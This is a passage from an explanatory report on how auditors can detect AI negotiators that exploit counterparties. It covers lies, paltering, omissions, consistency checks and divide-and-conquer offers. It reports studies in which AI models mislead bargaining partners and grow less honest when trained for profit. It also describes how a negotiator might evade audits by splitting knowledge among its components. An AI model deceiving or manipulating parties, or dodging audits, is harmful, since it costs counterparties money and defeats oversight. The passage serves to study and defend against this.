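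A negotiator trained for profit would probably pass an audit of typical cases if it behaved as Williams and colleagues' models did. If 2% of parties are susceptible, a random sample of 50 has only a 64% chance of including at least one of them, and the auditor needs about 150 for a 95% chance. Re-runs are more efficient because the auditor can give the susceptible trait to any party, but the auditor has to think of the trait first. A negotiator more capable than the auditor might respond to a combination of phrasing, timing and spelling that no human has a name for.

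The informed benchmark is less exposed to this problem. An auditor who tells C about its other buyer and sees the price rise by 15 doesn't need to know which cue led the negotiator to offer 75. But the benchmark works only if the auditor finds the missing fact and the negotiator behaves in a re-run as it does in a real deal. It also does little to detect exploitation of parties who knew all the facts and gave in because they were tired or frightened.

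A transcript doesn't record every cue an AI negotiator may use. In *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (Keskin, Buzcu and colleagues, 2026), 66 university students bargained over a shared holiday with a small humanoid robot that watched their faces. The robot estimated how positive and how agitated each student looked and adjusted its demands whenever this signal changed. It tended to hold firm when the signal rose and concede when it fell. Each student negotiated twice, once with the robot using a standard model of facial expressions and once with it using a model that adapted to that student's face.

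With the personalized model, the robot's average score rose from 0.73 to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Concessions rose from 28.1% to 37.4% of the students' moves, while the students' own scores barely changed. These effects are small, and in the first sessions alone they were even smaller and could have been due to chance. Reading faces more personally may therefore help the robot slightly, but the study doesn't show that reading faces helps in the first place, because it didn't compare either version with a robot that couldn't see them.

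Even so, an auditor re-running this design would need the video or the robot's readings, because the transcript would contain the offers but not the expressions that influenced them. It's also hard to say which list a smile belongs on. A student may smile because they like the offer, which is a preference, or because they are nervous and want the conversation to end.

### Where the law draws the line

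Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The distortion can be the system's aim or its effect, so an auditor wouldn't have to prove intent. A separate ban in the same article covers manipulative and deceptive techniques.

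Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, temporary hardship, such as unemployment or heavy debt, can count as a specific economic situation, but loneliness in general does not, because anyone may experience it. A sole trader who was deeply in debt might therefore be protected if a negotiator used that debt to extract ruinous terms. If B is a company, it is not protected, because the rule covers only natural persons. C would not be protected even as a sole trader, since not knowing about another buyer is not a listed vulnerability, and a loss of 5 on goods that cost 50 to supply would hardly be significant harm.

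New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act requires most businesses to disclose next to a price that an algorithm set it using the consumer's personal data. The act took effect in November 2025, after a federal court dismissed a challenge by the National Retail Federation, which argued that the notice violated retailers' freedom of speech. The notice doesn't reveal which data the business used or whether the price went up or down. A consumer who gets a discount for living near a rival shop sees the same notice as one who pays more because the algorithm predicts they won't compare prices.

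Other American proposals would ban "surveillance pricing", which usually means setting individual prices from personal data. AB 446, a 2025 California bill, combined such a ban with a list of permitted reasons for charging different prices. It would have allowed differences that came solely from the cost of serving different customers, and discounts with published conditions, such as those for students or veterans. Such a list is much easier to audit than a rule about misperception, because the auditor can check the costs against invoices and the discount conditions against the company's website.

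It also prohibits much accommodation. In Dubé and Misra's model, personalized pricing lowered the price for most of ZipRecruiter's customers, and few of those reductions would have come from lower costs or published discounts. The California bill, like New York's law, was written for consumers buying goods. A supplier in C's position, selling to a large company whose negotiator has read everyone else's messages, would have to rely on contract law or the company's own rules.

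## Testing what each party was told: lies, contradictions and omissions

A negotiator can exploit a party through conversation alone. If it talks C out of looking for another buyer, it can pay C 75 without making an offer that looks odd. An auditor with all the transcripts can compare what the negotiator told each party without estimating anyone's costs or alternatives.

### Comparing the channels

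The auditor starts by listing every factual claim the negotiator made, who heard it and when. The list would include "Two other suppliers have already signed" but not "we'd love to work with you". If a system runs 2,000 negotiations at once, another AI model will have to do most of the reading. At 20 claims per conversation, there would be 40,000 claims and about 800 million pairs of claims, so the auditor needs to sort the claims by subject and compare only those about the same thing.

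The auditor then sets aside statements of bargaining position, such as "75 is the most we can pay". These are often untrue, but experienced negotiators expect them.

The auditor next compares the remaining claims with each other and with the negotiator's records. Suppose the negotiator told A on Monday morning that the client needed the goods within a week, and told B an hour later that the client was in no hurry. Unless the client's plans changed within that hour, at least one of these claims was false, and the auditor can conclude this without knowing the client's schedule. The auditor needs to know when each claim was made, because "nobody else has signed" can be true on Monday and false on Tuesday. If the negotiator told all three sellers the same lie, their transcripts will agree, and the auditor can detect the lie only by checking the records.

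Finally, the auditor asks whether a false or missing statement changed a party's decision. Sometimes the party's own words provide evidence. In one conversation between AI models in *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a false claim about costs later appeared in the buyer's explanation of its position. More often, the auditor will have to re-run the negotiation without the lie.

The result then depends on what replaces the lie. Suppose the negotiator told C that nobody else was buying. Because C already thought so, deleting the sentence may leave the price at 75 and make the lie look harmless. Replacing it with the truth raises the price to 90. The actual harm is probably between these two results, because the lie may have stopped C from checking. If C would otherwise have had a one-in-three chance of finding the other buyer before signing, and would then have got 90 instead of 75, the lie cost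 it 5 on average.

### Why some bluffing is acceptable

The usual authority on bluffing is Rule 4.1(a) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which states use as a template. It forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to a third person. PLI's *Misrepresenting the Client's "Bottom Line"* explains that, under Comment 2 to the rule, estimates of price or value and a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement ordinarily don't count as facts, based on accepted conventions in negotiation.

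The law firm Stinson considers a lawyer who says a business is worth only $10 a share despite having an expert valuation of $15, and that $12 is "all I will offer" despite having authority to go up to $15. It reads the comment as implying that nobody in a negotiation should rely on such statements. If both sides discount them, they do little harm. Tolerating them also helps people keep their limits private, since someone who could only state their true limit or refuse to answer might reveal something about it by refusing.

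Knowingly giving a false cost figure, by contrast, breaks the rule, because the statement is factual, material and false. The Law for Lawyers Today's *Must Lawyers Always Tell the Truth Even When Negotiating Settlement Agreements* (2024) describes a lawyer who does this when the real cost of a proposal is only $20 per employee. ABA Journal's *Rules of the Game* introduces the bar association's 2006 ethics opinion on the subject with a harder case, in which the owner of an old car claims that another buyer has already offered more. People expect this from someone selling a used car, but whether another buyer made the offer is a matter of fact, so an auditor should check such claims just as they would check cost figures.

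The exception for bluffing has limits. Indisputably's *Negotiation Ethics for Real World Interactions (Part II)* stresses the word "ordinarily" in Comment 2, which leaves room for cases where a statement about price or settlement is a material fact. The law firm CMM LLP adds that a lawyer may never lie to a judge. If a judge asks how far a client has authorized the lawyer to go, the lawyer may decline to answer but may not answer falsely. The same rule would work for audits. A negotiator could bluff B about its limit but would have to tell the auditor the truth.

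It's less clear that the convention suits an AI negotiating with a small supplier. Lawyers often bargain with other lawyers, who know the convention, but a supplier dealing with a chatbot for the first time may take "75 is the most we can pay" literally. A client could adopt the stricter standard in *PieArena* (2026), a test of how AI models negotiate. *PieArena* counts false claims about the speaker's own budget, limits or outside option as lies, along with invented facts and approvals such as "my boss said". By this standard, the AI seller that misstated its lowest price for a stroller caddy lied, though under Comment 2 its claim would probably count only as a bluff.

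### Four versions of the talk with C

The cross-channel check detects some ways of keeping C ignorant better than others. Suppose C asks whether anyone else is buying its kind of goods, and the negotiator answers, "Nobody else is buying." A's transcript and the negotiator's records both show that this is false.

It could instead answer "I know of no other buyer." To show that this is a lie, the auditor has to establish what the negotiator knew at the time. A mentioned the other buyer in a different conversation, and the client may run a separate copy of the AI system for each supplier. If the copy talking to C had no access to A's conversation, its answer was honest. Rule 4.1(a) wouldn't cover it either, because it applies only to statements the lawyer knows to be false. But a client could then profit from withholding information from its copies. For example, one component could read every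 transcript and set the prices, while another talked to the suppliers without access to that information. An auditor can prevent this by treating all the components that contributed to C's deal as one speaker.

A third answer is "For the past three years, we've been the only company buying goods like yours." This is true if the other buyer entered the market last month. It agrees with the records and contradicts nothing in the other channels, but C will probably conclude that it has nobody else to sell to.

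In the fourth version, C remarks that the client seems to be the only buyer, rather than asking whether it is, and the negotiator moves on to delivery dates. The negotiator has made no claim, so an auditor has no statement to check.

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), which classifies deception by language models, would call the two lies fabrication, the true remark pragmatic distortion and the silence omission. A check that collects only the negotiator's claims will miss the distortion and the omission. The auditor can also list what each party said it believed and compare those beliefs with the negotiator's records.

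| Version | Checking the negotiator's claims | Also checking C's stated beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| "Nobody else is buying" | Caught | Caught |
| "I know of no other buyer" | Caught if the negotiator had A's information | Caught, or flagged as a false belief |
| True remark about the past three years | Missed | Flagged if C says what it believes |
| Silence | Missed | Flagged if C says what it believes |

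A flag means that a party signed while holding a false belief that the negotiator could have corrected, but it doesn't prove wrongdoing. Under the first comment to Rule 4.1, lawyers generally have no duty to inform an opposing party of relevant facts, according to teaching materials from UT Law CLE. Whether a negotiator has such a duty depends on its role. However, Indisputably says the rule also forbids omissions that amount to false statements. The negotiator's silence after C's remark comes close to this, because C could reasonably take it for agreement. If C never mentions its belief, even the extended check finds nothing.

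### Misleading people with true statements

The third version is called paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) tested how well it works compared with lying.

In their main face-to-face experiment, 80 students played the owner of a piece of land. They knew the land would be worth $36–44 million to someone building ordinary housing and more than $60 million to a commercial developer. The buyer, who was secretly working for the researchers, came from a firm known for housing but planned a commercial development. Each seller asked the buyer about the plans for the land. Depending on the condition, the buyer told the truth, lied, or gave answers such as "We have only ever developed residential property before", which was true. The sellers then wrote down the lowest price they would accept.

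| Buyer's answer | Sellers who expected commercial use | Lowest acceptable price, average |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.64 million |
| True but misleading | 8% | $46.46 million |
| Lie | 3% | $45.23 million |

Compared with telling the truth, paltering lowered the price by $7.18 million and lying lowered it by $8.41 million, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. An auditor who stopped this buyer from lying but still let it palter would have left it with about 85% of its advantage. The sellers trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally until the researchers revealed the buyer's plans, and then their trust in liars and palterers fell sharply.

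Francesca Gino, one of the five authors, lost her post at Harvard in 2025 over allegations of data manipulation in other papers, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page where her co-authors report who handled the data, three of the four say she helped to collect data for only one of the studies, and the fourth says he doesn't know. That study was a survey of 184 executives, in which 52% said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations and 21% said they lied that often. By the three co-authors' account, the experiment with the sellers doesn't rely on data she helped to collect.

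Paltering can also make negotiations fail. In an online version with 98 pairs, Rogers and colleagues told some buyers to palter and others to be honest. Among pairs that reached a deal, the buyers told to palter earned 16% more. But 15% of their negotiations failed, compared with 2% for the buyers told to be honest, and the two groups earned about the same once failures were included. A client with thousands of suppliers could try both approaches and learn which suppliers are unlikely to walk away.

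AI models already mislead each other when they bargain. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models bargain over groceries and told only one side the other's reservation price. Another model rated the informed side's honesty about its own reservation price from 0 to 4, where 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically true, and 2 meant withholding information without lying. All five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. Much of this would count as permitted bluffing, and the informed side still usually got the smaller share of the surplus. But when the researchers trained models for profit, they became better at bargaining and less honest.

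Rogers and colleagues also found that people who imagined paltering in reply to a direct question judged their own behaviour more harshly than people who imagined doing so unprompted, which suggests a practical test. An auditor could list every direct question that the negotiator could have answered from its records, then check whether the negotiator answered, openly declined or talked about something else. "I can't discuss other buyers" would pass, but the remark about the past three years would fail because C asked about the present. The auditor doesn't have to work out what C inferred. However, the test relies on parties to ask, and a skilled negotiator may be able to keep the question from coming up.

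### When persuasion becomes manipulation

In *Online Manipulation* (2019), the technology ethicists Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum explain what is wrong with misleading someone by telling the truth. They define manipulation as covertly influencing someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how they decide. It differs from persuasion, which appeals openly to reasons, and from coercion, which openly removes acceptable choices, because it depends on the person not seeing what is happening.

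An auditor can apply this by asking whether a tactic would still work if the negotiator explained it. The negotiator could tell B, "We're suggesting early payment because you're short of cash," and B would be just as interested. Telling C, "We're talking about the past three years so that you won't ask about this month," would defeat the tactic. Ordinary bluffing is a mixed case. B may not know the client's real limit, but the tactic itself is hidden only from a supplier that doesn't know buyers understate their limits.

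The account fits silence less well. C was wrong about its alternatives before the conversation began, and a negotiator that says nothing has hardly influenced C. Anyone who objects to the silence needs to show that the negotiator owed C the information or steered C away from the subject.

Susser and his co-authors also treat manipulation as intentional, which is hard to apply to an AI negotiator. A system trained for profit may use the remark about the past three years because similar remarks led to cheaper contracts, with no record of any plan to mislead. The auditor can instead test whether the negotiator makes the remark to invented suppliers that don't know about the other buyer, but rarely to otherwise identical ones that do. That pattern would be evidence that it targets suppliers who lack this information, even if nobody can say what the system intended.

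### What a program can check

The auditor may not be able to judge whether a superhuman negotiator's claims are correct, but can still check whether they are consistent with each other. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) developed this approach for AI systems whose answers people can't verify. If a model's answers to related questions are inconsistent, at least one of them is wrong, though the check can't show which.

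They tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. Rotating or mirroring the board in positions without pawns or castling doesn't change who is winning. But in 0.09% of 200,000 such positions, the program's evaluation changed by more than 0.5 on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. They also asked GPT-4 for the probability of an event and, separately, of its opposite. In 10.9% of cases, the sum of the two probabilities was more than 20 percentage points away from 100%.

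Those models are old now, but the method has developed. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures an inconsistency by the guaranteed profit someone could make by betting against the forecasts. A simple version would work for a negotiator. Suppose the negotiator tells supplier A that the client has a 30% chance of cancelling the project, and at the same time tells supplier B that the chance is 60%. If someone could buy a bet that pays $1 on cancellation at 30 cents and sell the same bet at 60 cents, they would gain 30 cents whether or not the client cancelled. An auditor could use this figure to rank thousands of contradictions by size, though it doesn't measure how much any supplier lost.

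Passing these checks proves little. Fluri and colleagues warn that finding no inconsistency doesn't mean there are no errors, and this applies even more to lies. Leela became more consistent when it searched more positions before each evaluation. A more capable negotiator would probably be more consistent too, including in its lies, because it could keep track of what it had told each party. Fluri and colleagues suggest that telling the truth makes consistency easier, but that advantage may be very small for a system with a perfect record of its conversations.

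Other checks compare a negotiator's behaviour with fixed rules. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) presents SovereignNegotiation-Bench, which tests AI negotiators on duties they owe their own clients, such as keeping secrets and staying within their authority. Its 1,764 scenarios range from refunds to rental deposits. To test confidentiality, it gives the negotiator distinctive details, such as an account balance, and a program searches the outgoing messages for them. The headline results do not rely on another AI model's judgement of the negotiator.

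Across 17 openly available models with up to 120 billion parameters, 48% of the agreements broke at least one duty. An auditor who treated a signed agreement as a sign of good conduct would have been wrong about half the time. Liu didn't test the leading commercial systems.

Liu's checks mostly cover duties to the client, and an auditor acting for the suppliers has different concerns. The check closest to those concerns tests for false claims to the other side. It is the only one Liu leaves to an AI judge, because a program can easily find an account number in a message, but deciding whether "demand has been soft lately" is false requires interpretation. The paper describes the procedure but reports no results from it.

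A client could automate more of the checking by requiring its negotiator to attach a record to every factual claim. If the negotiator says two suppliers have signed, it would have to point to two signed contracts. A program could then check dates, quantities and prices, leaving only the vaguer claims to a reader. The auditor could also use Liu's idea of distinctive details, planting one in A's conversation and searching for it in C's. But a text search would miss cases where the negotiator used what A said to price C's deal without mentioning it.

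### Truthful, consistent and still exploitative

The main objection to testing statements is that a negotiator could pass every check so far and still exploit people through emphasis. It could tell every supplier the same true facts and answer every question, but choose for each one the order and wording that led it to accept less.

Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, found that language models shift their emphasis in this way without being told to mislead. They gave 12 model configurations 160 scenarios, each with three facts in favour of a decision and three against. Each model wrote one neutral summary and one on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as a bank that wanted people to invest. The goal hardly changed which facts the models included. On a scale where dropping one of the three unfavourable facts would score 0.33, the largest average change was 0.03. But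 the models put favourable facts before unfavourable ones more often, raising the share of pairs in that order by 4 to 17 percentage points, and every model's wording became more favourable.

An auditor looking for omissions would have passed nearly all of these summaries. However, the models wrote them from a list of six facts, which probably encouraged them to mention all six. A negotiator without such a list may leave more out. Giannouris and colleagues also didn't test whether the changes affected anyone's decisions.

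Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how large a price increase a product's wording could offset. They showed AI shopping assistants two equivalent products and added a sentence to one, which they assumed to be true. They then raised that product's price until the assistant chose it only half the time. For GPT-4o choosing headphones, "Recommended by audio experts" offset a price increase of 19.8%, while "Only a few left in stock" offset 1.6%. When one description said that 9 out of 10 buyers keep the product and the other said that 1 out of 10 returns it, the first was worth 22.3% more, although both state the same fact.

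This lets the auditor measure how much the negotiator's emphasis was worth to the client. For the contract that offers a supplier 4 extra in return for a penalty of 1 per late delivery, the auditor shows a stand-in supplier the negotiator's actual message, then a neutral version with the same facts. If the stand-in accepts 4 after the first but asks for 6 after the second, the negotiator's presentation saved the client 2.

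The weak point is that the stand-in may not react as the real party would. The experts' recommendation had an effect of 19.8% with GPT-4o but only 1.6% with Claude Sonnet, partly because Claude Sonnet reacted more strongly to price. All the shoppers were AI models, and people may respond differently again. A negotiator that has studied one supplier's past messages could also choose wording that works only on that supplier, and so not on the stand-in.

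The informed benchmark doesn't fully answer the objection either, because it helps only if the emphasis left the supplier with a false belief. A supplier who reads that 9 out of 10 buyers keep a product already knows that 1 out of 10 returns it, so the auditor has no missing fact to add.

If there are enough suppliers, the auditor can compare what the negotiator emphasized to each. Different emphasis is often proper, since a supplier short of cash should hear about early payment first, so the auditor should compare how clearly the negotiator presented each supplier's largest likely cost. If suppliers who usually deliver on time read about the late-delivery penalty in the first paragraph, and those with poor delivery records find it near the end in vaguer language, the negotiator has hidden the penalty from the suppliers most likely to pay it. A client could prevent this by requiring a plain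 sentence before signing, such as "On last year's deliveries, this penalty would have cost you 10." With only five suppliers, the auditor is unlikely to find a reliable pattern, and this requirement would do more good than comparing wording.

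## Testing the effect on the parties as a group: gains from keeping them apart

Every deal can pass the tests described so far while the parties lose heavily as a group. This happens when one party's signing changes what the others can get by refusing. Each party then weighs its offer against an alternative that the negotiator's other deals have already weakened.

### Two plaintiffs and one company

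Suppose a company has done 3 units of damage to each of two people, and suing it would cost 4 in total, whether one of them sues or both do. Together they would win 6 and have 2 left to share after costs, but a plaintiff who sued alone would win 3, spend 4 and lose 1 overall. Rutkowski and Stremitzer (2026) use these figures in *Plaintiffs Exploiting Plaintiffs* to explain the model in Che and Spier's *Exploiting Plaintiffs Through Settlement* (2007).

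The company's negotiator offers one plaintiff slightly more than 1 and the other nothing, and both can see the two offers. The first accepts, because a trial would bring only 1 even if the other plaintiff joined in. The second could now sue only at a loss, so the case is over. The company pays just over 1 to settle claims that were worth 2 to the plaintiffs together. Economists call these divide-and-conquer offers, because they win over some parties so that the rest lose their reason or power to refuse.

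This negotiation passes most of the earlier tests. The plaintiff who got nothing had an outside option worth nothing once the other had settled. The one who got just over 1 got more than they would have at trial. Both knew all the relevant facts, so they are at their informed benchmarks, and the negotiator told no lies. Only a comparison between the parties gives an auditor reason for concern, because two identical plaintiffs got different amounts.

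The negotiator can avoid even that alarm by approaching the plaintiffs one after the other. It offers the first plaintiff nothing. If she refuses, it will pay the second just over 1, leaving the first with a case that isn't worth bringing, so she may as well accept. The second plaintiff then has no case worth bringing either and also settles for nothing. Both have received the same terms, and together they have lost the whole 2.

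A rule against unequal offers wouldn't prevent this. Such rules usually require the company to give later plaintiffs whatever earlier ones accepted, and a company that offers both plaintiffs nothing complies. If the first plaintiff refuses, the company has no accepted offer to match, so it can still pay the second one more. Che and Spier conclude that the first plaintiff gives in because the company can raise the later offer.

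The loss also grows with the number of plaintiffs. Let N identical plaintiffs have total damages D and a shared trial cost C. If the company makes all its offers at once, the cheapest set that everyone accepts pays plaintiff number i

max(0, D/N − C/i),

which is what a plaintiff would gain at trial in a group of i people. With total damages of 6 and a trial cost of 4, the formula gives these results:

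| Number of plaintiffs | Total the company pays | How many get nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | None |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 6 |
| Very many | 0.38 | Two-thirds |

The plaintiffs lose out because they have no way to pay each other. They can already coordinate, since the model lets any group of them refuse together when that would make all its members better off, but the plaintiff with the generous offer wouldn't gain by refusing. If the second plaintiff could give the first 0.5 to refuse, they would go to trial, and the second would end up with 0.5 instead of nothing and the first with 1.5 instead of about 1. Che and Spier show that a unanimous vote on the whole settlement would also recover the full 2, because the plaintiff with the worst offer could veto it. When the company makes its offers all at once, a binding promise by the plaintiffs to refuse unequal offers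 would do the same.

Unequal terms don't prove that the company gained, either. Rutkowski and Stremitzer consider a case in which the plaintiffs take turns making take-it-or-leave-it demands. Suppose a trial would cost the company 2 in legal fees as well as the 6 in damages. The first plaintiff can then demand 8, and the company will pay, because if it refused, the second plaintiff could demand the same. Once the first has settled, the second has no case and gets nothing. The company is no better off than at trial, and the first plaintiff has gained what the second lost. An auditor who looked only at the gap between the two settlements would wrongly blame the company.

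### When unequal offers work

The problem extends well beyond lawsuits. *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) models one side making offers to many parties, each of whom cares about the deals the others sign. Its examples include shareholders deciding whether to sell to a corporate raider and creditors of a struggling firm deciding whether to swap their debt for shares.

He found that the source of the distortion depends on who can see the offers. When everyone can see them, the side making the offers gains by worsening the position of anyone who refuses, so the distortion comes from the effects on parties that don't sign. When each party sees only its own offer, the distortion comes from the effects on parties that do. For example, a manufacturer selling a component to rival firms would like to promise each firm that it will limit its sales to the others. If the deals are private,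 no firm can rely on that promise, and the manufacturer has a reason to sell too much.

Segal also considered a negotiator that can make each party's deal depend on how the others reply. It can arrange the deals that create the largest total surplus while threatening anyone who refuses with the harshest outcome available. An auditor therefore can't take a large total surplus as a sign that the parties did well. But the threat works only if each party's reply affects the outcome, and Segal shows that this effect fades when there are very many parties and a few replies get lost.

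In 2000, Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston worked out when unequal offers are sure to succeed, using a model of exclusive contracts that Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley proposed in 1991. In the model, an established seller faces a more efficient rival that will enter only if it can sell to both of the market's two buyers. If either buyer signs an exclusive contract with the established seller, the rival stays out and both buyers pay a higher price.

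In *Naked exclusion in the lab* (Boone, Müller and Suetens, 2011), keeping the rival out is worth 450 to the seller and costs each buyer 335. A seller that has to offer both buyers the same amount can't afford to compensate them, since that would take 670. Each buyer does best to refuse if it trusts the other to refuse too. But a seller allowed to offer different amounts can pay one buyer 336 and the other nothing, and still keep 114. If it approaches the buyers in turn, it should in theory pay almost nothing, for the same reason as in the lawsuit.

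Unequal offers are sure to work when the gain from controlling the whole group exceeds what the negotiator must give to win over the few members it needs. If the negotiator makes equal offers that can't compensate everyone, its success depends on the parties not trusting each other.

### Identical pay and a smaller total

If the parties can see each other's terms, a negotiator may have to treat identical parties differently. Eyal Winter showed this in 2004 for a firm that wants a team to work hard. Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport (2020), in *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations*, found that when the terms are secret, the firm pays identical workers identical bonuses and pays less in total.

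In their simplest example, a project succeeds only if two workers each complete their own task. A worker who makes an effort always completes the task, and one who shirks completes it with probability p. Effort costs the worker c. The firm sees only whether the project succeeded, so it can promise a bonus only for success. Let c be 1 and p be 0.5.

A worker who is sure the other will work needs a bonus of 2, because effort raises the chance of success from 50% to 100%. One who expects the other to shirk needs 4, because effort then raises the chance only from 25% to 50%. If the firm offered each worker 2, both might work, but both might also shirk, each expecting the other to. To rule out shirking with open offers, the firm has to offer 4 to one worker, who will then work whatever the other does, and 2 to the other, for a total of 6.

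With secret offers, the firm can do better by leaving both workers unsure of their rank. It picks a whole number at random from 1 to m, gives it to one worker, also chosen at random, and gives the next number up to the other. Each worker sees only their own number. The worker with number 1 is offered a bonus of 4, which is enough to make them work whatever the other does. A worker with number 2 knows that the other has either 1 or 3, with equal probability, so there is at least an even chance that the other will work. At even odds, a worker needs a bonus of c / (½(1 − p) + ½p(1 − p)), or about 2.67, so that is enough for number 2. The same reasoning then applies to number 3 and to each number up to m. Only the worker with the top number, m + 1, is offered 2, because they know that the other has a lower number and will therefore work.

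| Scheme | Bonuses | Average total |
|---|---|---|
| Open offers | 4 and 2 | 6 |
| Secret, m = 2 | 4 and 2.67, or 2.67 and 2 | 5.67 |
| Secret, m = 10 | Usually 2.67 each | 5.40 |
| Secret, m very large | Almost always 2.67 each | 5.33 |

(In all of these, the firm adds a tiny amount to each bonus to break ties.)

An auditor comparing the two workers would be suspicious of the open offers and satisfied with the secret ones, although the workers get 0.67 less in total under secrecy. The firm's gain comes entirely from each worker not knowing the other's terms, and an auditor can't detect it from the terms themselves.

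Halac and colleagues show that when workers can choose to disclose their offers in a form that others can check, there is an equilibrium in which they all do, and the firm can then do no better with secret offers than with open ones. If a worker stays silent, the others assume the terms that would discourage them most, so silence doesn't help. The disclosure must be checkable because a worker might otherwise lie about the bonus. Halac and colleagues suggest that this may be why so many firms forbid their staff to discuss pay.

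This is a model of how to motivate a team cheaply, and nothing in it shows that the firm is preying on anyone. The workers know the odds, nobody deceives them, and each ends up 1.67 ahead after the cost of effort. The worker who would have had the low bonus under open offers gains 0.67 from secrecy, while the other loses 1.33. If workers dislike risk, the even pay can make them better off overall, even though the total is smaller. Unlike the plaintiffs, these workers would not necessarily earn more by trusting each other, because the firm would then need to pay them only 2 each.

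### Whether the strategy survives secrecy

An AI negotiator that uses separate channels makes secret offers by default, so it matters whether divide-and-conquer offers work in secret. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, find that such offers can't arise in equilibrium if the parties have passive beliefs, meaning that a party that gets an unexpected offer doesn't change its mind about what the others have been offered. They apply the result to settlement talks, among other things.

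Suppose neither of the two plaintiffs can see the other's offer, and the negotiator plans to offer just over 1 to the first and nothing to the second. If the first plaintiff expects the second to settle for nothing, she expects that she would be alone at trial and lose money. So she will settle for nothing too. The negotiator then has no reason to offer her more, and the plaintiffs are no longer divided.

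That leaves the plaintiffs no better off, since both now settle for nothing. Boone and colleagues derive the same outcome for exclusive contracts. With simultaneous secret offers and passive beliefs, the seller offers nothing to either buyer and both sign. Secret offers are therefore unsafe for the parties, even though divide-and-conquer offers can't arise in secret.

Miklós-Thal and Shaffer's result need not conflict with the one on workers' bonuses, because the two papers make different assumptions about commitment. In Halac and colleagues' model, the firm commits in advance to a lottery over bonuses, and the workers know the odds. Passive beliefs describe what parties think when an offer surprises them, so they matter only if the negotiator is free to depart from what the parties expect. The papers also address different questions. Halac and colleagues look for the cheapest scheme that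 leaves hard work as the only equilibrium, while Miklós-Thal and Shaffer ask which offers can appear in any equilibrium at all.

An AI negotiator could fit either model. One that makes thousands of similar deals with the same software is close to being committed, because suppliers can learn its habits, while one that negotiates a single treaty among five governments is not. The assumption of passive beliefs may also describe real suppliers poorly. A supplier that gets a surprisingly low offer might well suspect that its competitors have already signed, and a persuasive negotiator could encourage that suspicion.

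### Exclusion in the laboratory

Experiments on exclusive contracts show how far people behave as these models predict. Boone and colleagues had 198 students play the game with one seller and two buyers, 20 times each, with new partners every round. If both buyers refused, they earned 500 each and the seller earned 50. If either signed, each buyer earned 165 plus any payment they had accepted, and the seller earned 500 minus what it had paid. The students were in one of four versions:

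| How the seller made offers | Rounds in which it kept the rival out | Average payment when it did | Buyers' combined earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same offer to both, at once | 53% | 286 | 791 |
| Different offers, at once, visible to both | 59% | 254 | 755 |
| In turn, first offer visible to second buyer | 81% | 248 | 658 |
| In turn, first offer hidden from second buyer | 74% | 261 | 693 |

The buyers could have earned 1,000 between them by always refusing. When the seller approached them in turn, with the first offer visible, they lost about a third of that.

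Letting the seller make unequal offers made little difference by itself. The gap between 53% and 59% could easily have been chance. Exclusion became clearly more common only when the seller also approached the buyers one at a time. Contrary to the theory, the seller never secured exclusion for almost nothing, because first buyers hardly ever accepted 35 or less. People commonly refuse insulting offers in bargaining experiments, even when refusing costs them money.

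When sellers could make different offers at the same time, about 27% of their pairs of offers followed the textbook version of divide and conquer, in which the seller offers one buyer enough to be sure of acceptance and the other little or nothing. These pairs did surprisingly badly, earning the seller 119 on average, compared with 183 for all other pairs. Pairs of moderate offers earned 208, because buyers often signed for fear that the other would. A negotiator trained for profit could well learn to make moderate offers to everyone, and an auditor who looked only for a generous offer next to a tiny one would miss this.

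The experiments give conflicting results on secrecy. Landeo and Spier (2008), in *Naked Exclusion*, reported that secret offers reduced the seller's power to exclude the rival profitably. In a paper also titled *Naked Exclusion*, which came before the one with the four versions above, Boone, Müller and Suetens found that unequal offers increased exclusion only when the seller made them one after another and in secret. In their 2011 experiment, hiding the first offer had no significant effect.

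The results may differ partly because the designs did. In the earlier experiment by Boone and colleagues, everyone had first played a version with equal offers, in which the buyers often did well. This may have made the buyers more stubborn afterwards, and the researchers regard the 2011 data as superseding that experiment. Landeo and Spier let the seller choose from only four possible payments. In the 2011 experiment, the second buyer always knew whether the first had signed, even when the payment was hidden. An AI negotiator with separate channels can hide both the payment and the signing, which Boone and colleagues' main comparison doesn't test. They also ran a version with simultaneous secret offers. In it, the seller excluded the rival about as often as in the other simultaneous versions, at a significantly lower cost than when both buyers got the same offer.

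Letting the buyers talk to each other is only a partial remedy. In the published version of Landeo and Spier's *Naked Exclusion* (2009), communication made exclusion less likely and the seller's offers more generous when the seller had to treat both buyers alike. But when the seller could treat them differently, it responded to communication with divide-and-conquer offers, and exclusion was more likely than under equal treatment. Their follow-up, *Exclusive Dealing and Market Foreclosure* (2012), added a fourth player as the rival, and messages between the rival and the buyers helped the buyers hold out together.

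### Comparing the total with what the group could have had

To test for this effect, the auditor adds up what the parties got and compares the total with what they would have got by bargaining as a group. In the lawsuit, the plaintiffs got a total of about 1, or nothing if the negotiator approached them one after another.

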